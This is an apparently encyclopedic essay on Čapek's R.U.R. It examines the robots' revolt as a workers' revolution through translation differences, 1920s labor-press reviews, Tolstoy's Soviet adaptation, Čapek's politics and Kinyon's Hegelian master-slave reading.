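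This is a fair account of Domin and Alquist, since each has noticed something about work that the other neglects. It is less convincing about blame, because people can all have good reasons and still have unequal power to stop what they are doing. Čapek's list also leaves out the shareholders who refused the limits and the workmen who smashed the robots, who never come on stage to give their reasons.

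## The revolt as a workers' uprising

Unlike those workmen, the robots explain themselves. While the managers are celebrating the end of the revolt, the mail boat arrives on time, carrying only bales of a printed manifesto. In the 1923 English version, the robots address it to "Robots throughout the world", much as Marx and Engels called on the workers of the world to unite. They call man a parasite and order one another to kill every man and woman but preserve the factories, railways, mines and raw materials, and then return to work.

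The manifesto is the best evidence for the class reading, in which the robots are the working class and their revolt is a workers' revolution. Other details also support this reading. In the 1923 version, robot "workmen, sailors and soldiers" issue the first appeal from Le Havre. In Russia in 1917, workers, soldiers and sailors elected the councils, or soviets, that gave the new state its name. The robots seize the telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and after their victory they have a Central Committee, like the Bolshevik party. Radius complains to Helena that robots can do everything while people only give orders. When he spares Alquist, he explains, "He is a worker" (in Wyllie's translation of Čapek's full text).

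Some of this labor language comes from the translators. *The Phenomenology of Robots* (Kinyon, 1999) quotes the Czech manifesto, in which the robots call themselves the *první rasová organisace*, the "first racial organization". The 1923 translation has "International" instead, a name socialists and communists gave their worldwide associations, and Wyllie's has "union". Both make the manifesto sound closer to labor politics than Čapek's original does. But the appeal to the robots of the world is in the Czech too, and the Central Committee is in both English texts.

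### National Robots

Domin plans to answer the revolt by building a robot factory in every country. Each factory will make robots of a different color and language, instead of universal robots. People will teach them to hate any robot with a different factory mark.

Hallemeier, who has been drinking, is delighted. In Wyllie's translation, he looks forward to black, Swedish, Italian and Chinese robots, and to what will happen if anyone "talks to them about organisation and brotherhood", but a hiccup interrupts him. The 1923 version cuts him off before he mentions organization, even though the plan is meant to prevent it. Similarly, in 1914 most European socialist parties supported their own governments in the war after years of promising international solidarity.

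On the morning of the siege, Domin tells Helena that it would be easier to make bolts and screws rebel than robots. Yet his plan to teach robots to hate other robots makes sense only if they can recognize their common interests, so by proposing it he treats them as workers who might organize.

### What the robots want

Radius is harder to fit into the class reading because he rejects having a master yet wants to be one himself. He smashes statues, tells Helena that he will not work for her and says he wants no master. She offers to have him put in charge of other robots, but he wants to be master over people.

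In Wyllie's translation, Radius declares after the massacre that the world belongs to the strongest and that whoever wishes to live must dominate. He demands "more space for robots", which suits a racial organization better than a union. Even Alquist, whom he has just recognized as a fellow worker, will have to build houses for the robots and serve them. The robots have taken their idea of freedom from their masters. When Alquist later asks why they destroyed mankind, they reply that killing and domination are necessary to be like people, and they tell him to read history.

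The robots also make no alliance with human workers. Their manifesto exempts nobody, and they kill the men in the power station, who have stayed to keep the current running.

The robots are not wage workers either. When Helena says her town council engaged some robots as street sweepers, Domin corrects her, saying the council bought them. A wage worker sells his labor for a time and can leave, at least in law, whereas a robot is itself sold. It earns nothing, and if it stops working the company can crush it. This is slavery, which is harsher even than *robota*. Slaves are workers too, so the revolt is still about labor, but the robots never ask for wages or shorter hours.

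After the revolt the robots lengthen their working hours, as they tell Alquist in Wyllie's translation. In the 1923 version, a year after their victory, they tell him that they have dug a billion tons of coal and that nine million spindles are running day and night. They have no room left for what they have made. When Alquist asks who it is for, they say they had meant it for future generations, which they cannot produce.

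The robots' revolt is a strange workers' revolution because it frees nobody from work. The robots take over the factories but find no purpose for them other than production, even though they have killed all the customers and young Rossum designed them to need very little themselves.

### Who started it

The robots' working conditions may not have caused the revolt. Gall confesses during the siege that he began altering robots three years earlier, chiefly by increasing their "irritability". He believes this explains the revolt, because the altered robots stopped being machines, became aware of their strength and began to hate people. Helena had asked for the changes, hoping that more human robots would hate people less, but Domin tells her that nobody can hate man more than man.

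Busman objects that Gall altered only one robot in a million, but a few hundred leaders can be enough to start a revolt. Radius is one of Gall's robots. So is Damon, and in the full text Gall mentions that a firm in Le Havre bought him. The robots form their first organization in Le Havre, a clue that Gall's robots helped start the revolt. The 1923 version omits both Damon and this clue.

The revolt probably began because of Gall's changes and succeeded because of the number of robots, which Busman points to. In the 1923 version, Hallemeier estimates that robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and that a hundredth of them would be enough to win.

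This fits poorly with the simplest class reading, since hundreds of millions of ordinary robots had done the same work for years without organizing. But Lenin thought human workers also needed a small party of committed revolutionaries to lead them to revolution, and Gall had accidentally given the robots something like one.

### Reviewers and trade unionists

In December 1920, a few weeks before the premiere, the left wing of Czechoslovakia's Social Democratic party called a general strike, and the government put down the uprising. Čapek had finished the play that spring, so the strike cannot have influenced what he wrote. It may have affected how Prague audiences understood the robots' revolt, but the timing alone does not prove that it did.

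The American evidence is much better. In *Why Do Robots Rebel?*, Higbie (2012) compared mainstream reviews with the labor press and found a split along class lines. Mainstream reviewers sided with the human characters, while labor writers usually identified with the robots to some degree.

In the *New York Times* in October 1922, John Corbin considered whether Čapek was more of a socialist or a nihilist. The conflict and the rebels' language reminded him of Russia. He also connected the play with a bestseller by Lothrop Stoddard, who explained revolutions as attacks on civilization by people he considered inferior. Corbin thought the danger to civilization came from "the mechanized human being", whose intelligence and sympathy had been stunted by industry.

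William Perlman of Brooklyn blamed the reformers in a letter that the *Times* printed in February 1923. He complained that factories told workers not to think while philanthropists built them libraries and taught them to want better things. He thought the Russian Revolution showed that a little knowledge was dangerous. His complaint fits part of the plot, since Helena gave Radius a job in the library so that he could read everything. But Perlman also thought that workers lacked intelligence, whereas Helena tells Radius that his brain is better than hers.

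That same month, the magazine *Labor Age* recommended the play as a warning to capitalism and a symbol of the Russian Revolution. It complained that Čapek gave a weak answer to the question of how workers could rule once they were free, though it admitted that this question was the hardest of all. The complaint is reasonable, since the freed robots can think of nothing to do except spin more thread.

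Rosa Knuuti reviewed the play in June 1923 for the *Industrial Pioneer*, a magazine of the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. She thought employers would like just such a formula for standardized workers. She was convinced that workers would not let the "master class" turn them into robots, but she believed capitalism was moving in that direction.

Knuuti also explained that the "people" whom the robots kill are the ruling class. This reading conveniently leaves out the murdered workers, but the play gives it some support. Domin wanted to turn all mankind into an aristocracy, and Alquist says in the full text that nobody needs to work any more. If they are right, almost everyone lives off the robots and "parasite" is a fair description, though not of the men in the power station.

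The Electrical Workers' journal was more cheerful in December 1929, when the play was about to tour the country. It reported that the robots "formed a union, took over the world" and ran it for themselves. All these writers knew the play in Selver's English translation. They largely agreed that the robots stood for workers but disagreed about whether the workers were right to rebel.

### From rebels to metal machines

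In the first New York and Chicago productions, the robots wore black trousers, gray tops and angular haircuts, and a poster for the New York run showed clenched fists in front of a city. Later productions put the robots in helmets, which were riveted in the 1929 New York production and metallic, worn with shoulder pads, in the BBC's 1938 television version.

The same change happened outside the theater. In January 1929 a British showman brought "Eric Robot", a metal automaton with "R.U.R." on its chest, to New York. Two years later, the American Federation of Musicians campaigned against recorded music in movie theaters with advertisements that showed a villainous robot replacing real culture with "canned music". Higbie concludes that by the 1930s the robot had become a symbol of technological unemployment, the loss of work because machines do it more cheaply. The *New York Times* wrote in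 1933 that "robot" had once meant men reduced to machines and now meant machines raised almost to the level of humanity.

Higbie's two explanations are that labor and radical writers had discredited the idea of workers as a mindless threat to civilization, and that capital had gained power over how people imagined industrial work. As a result, the robot lost its point of view. A metal machine can take someone's job, but nobody wonders whether it resents the work. In 1927, *Labor Age* joked that the Televox, Westinghouse's new remote-controlled switch, would make a docile worker, with no need for company unions or labor spies.

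The metal robot was partly faithful to the play, in which Busman was already selling robots that put people out of work, but it left out the revolt. Čapek disliked the change. *Robot vs Worker* (Romanenko and Shcherbinina, 2022) quotes a 1935 article in which he remarked that the world needed mechanical robots because people believed in machines more than in life.

### Tolstoy's workers

*Riot of the Machines*, a Soviet adaptation of 1924, made the robots more like workers. Soviet censors had already rejected two translations of *R.U.R.* on ideological grounds when the novelist Aleksei Tolstoy, newly back from emigration, took up the play. He worked from a translation by the director Georgy Krol and finished the adaptation within two months. According to Feletto's *Robot e rabotnik* (2024), it led to a court case between the two men.

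Tolstoy dropped the word "robot" and called the artificial beings *rabotniki*, "workers". Human workmen smash the robots that have taken their jobs in Čapek's play, but in Tolstoy's they join the robots against their common masters, and one workman warns, "We will teach them to hate you too." A character called Mikhail dictates an appeal to Adam, an artificial worker, in which he asks who mines the coal, tills the land and builds the cities, and answers "only you".

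Tolstoy also added a character called the Philistine, who buys an artificial worker and sends it out to find money. During the revolt, one of the workers catches him in the street without a pass. He tries to get away by claiming that he is artificial too, and was made in the first Soviet factory in Moscow. Romanenko and Shcherbinina point out that the only difference left between a human being and a robot is where each was made.

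Tolstoy's changes help show how the revolt in Čapek's play differs from a workers' revolution. To make it one, Tolstoy had to put human workers on the robots' side and give both groups the same enemy, neither of which Čapek had done.

Feletto adds that Soviet industry was importing Taylor's methods and Ford's assembly line in those years, and that the poet and trade union leader Aleksei Gastev hoped to turn the worker into a machine. Knuuti had feared that capitalists would do this, but Gastev wanted it for socialism. Young Rossum's question of how much of a man a job needs was still open after the factories changed owners.

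### Čapek's politics

Čapek's own view of the revolt was closer to Corbin's fears than to Tolstoy's hopes. In a letter that Higbie quotes, he explained his hopeful ending to Olga Scheinpflugová, the actress he later married. He wrote that, as the author, he had led his "dull mechanisms" wherever he wanted, and that he became anxious that somebody else might "lead the ignorant mass man against the world and God". Higbie says earlier drafts ended with the robots' triumph, which does not match Holý's account of the first version.

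The letter shows that the reviewers did not invent the link between the robots and the masses. But Čapek warns about someone who uses the masses for his own purposes, which does not quite fit the play. Domin looks for an outside agitator but cannot think of one, and the robots' leaders are robots themselves.

Čapek stated his politics more fully in a 1924 essay, "Why I Am Not a Communist". In the passage Kinyon translates, he says the bourgeoisie is foreign to him because it cannot or will not help, and communism is equally foreign because it brings the flag of revolution instead of help. He puns on two Czech words, saying that communism's slogan is *moc* ("power") rather than *pomoc* ("help").

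Kinyon applies this description to Radius, who speaks for all robots but wants to rule. It fits him well, but it is weak evidence of what Čapek intended in 1920, because he wrote it four years later, when Czechoslovakia already had its own Communist party. Nor does it show that Čapek sided with the managers, since he rejects the bourgeoisie in the same sentence and had said a year earlier that even the robots were right to revolt.

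### Masters, slaves and death

Kinyon's main argument is about how the robots face death, and it starts from Hegel's account of the master and the slave in *Phenomenology of Mind*. Two people fight because each wants the other to recognize him as independent. A winner who kills his opponent has nobody left to recognize him. The one who is willing to risk death becomes the master, and the other gives in and works for him. But the master comes to depend on what the slave makes, while the slave gains a kind of independence by making it.

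Radius falls into this trap. He tells Helena to send him to the stamping mill, and he wants to be *pán lidí*, "lord of humans". Czech speakers usually leave out the pronoun "I" (*já*), as Radius does when he says that he wants no lord, but he includes it when he says that he wants to be lord of humans. He then has all of them killed except Alquist, which leaves him only one human to rule. The class reading has trouble explaining why such a complete victory is worth so little to the winners, but Kinyon's reading explains it well. The robots also have a practical problem, since they cannot make more robots.

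Kinyon's reading of Radius as fearless depends on the full text of the play. In the 1923 version, Radius trembles when Gall tells him that the mill will grind him to powder and make him scream, and Gall finds Radius's heart "fluttering with nervousness".

Hegel's story also does not fit how the robots became slaves. His slave gives in because he values his life, whereas the factory made the robots obedient from the start. In the first scene, Helena asks Sulla what would happen if someone cut her open, and Sulla replies that she would cease to move. A robot like that cannot bravely risk its life, because its life does not yet matter to it.

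The robots learn to value their lives mostly after the revolt. In the laboratory, they tell Alquist that terror and pain have turned them from machines into souls. Damon at first speaks only as the government of the robots and orders Alquist to experiment on living bodies, without caring whose. When Alquist chooses him, he asks, "Why me exactly?" Kinyon compares this with Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow, since Damon hesitates when his own rule applies to him. Damon submits, but under the knife he stammers *ži—žiju*, "I live". Primus then offers his life for the robot Helena, knowing what he would lose.

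The class reading explains little about these scenes, because the revolution is already over. Kinyon argues that they are essential because taking power did not complete the robots' change into people. Still, Kinyon relies partly on Alexandre Kojève, a philosopher who read Hegel through Marx, and both readings give weight to Radius's complaint that robots make everything while people only command.

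Kinyon is also less sure than Alquist that the ending is happy. In his last speech, Alquist reads aloud God's instruction that humans should rule over every living thing. The Czech verb is *panujte*, which contains *pán*, Radius's word for a master. Kinyon suspects that the new Adam and Eve may begin another violent cycle of masters and servants.
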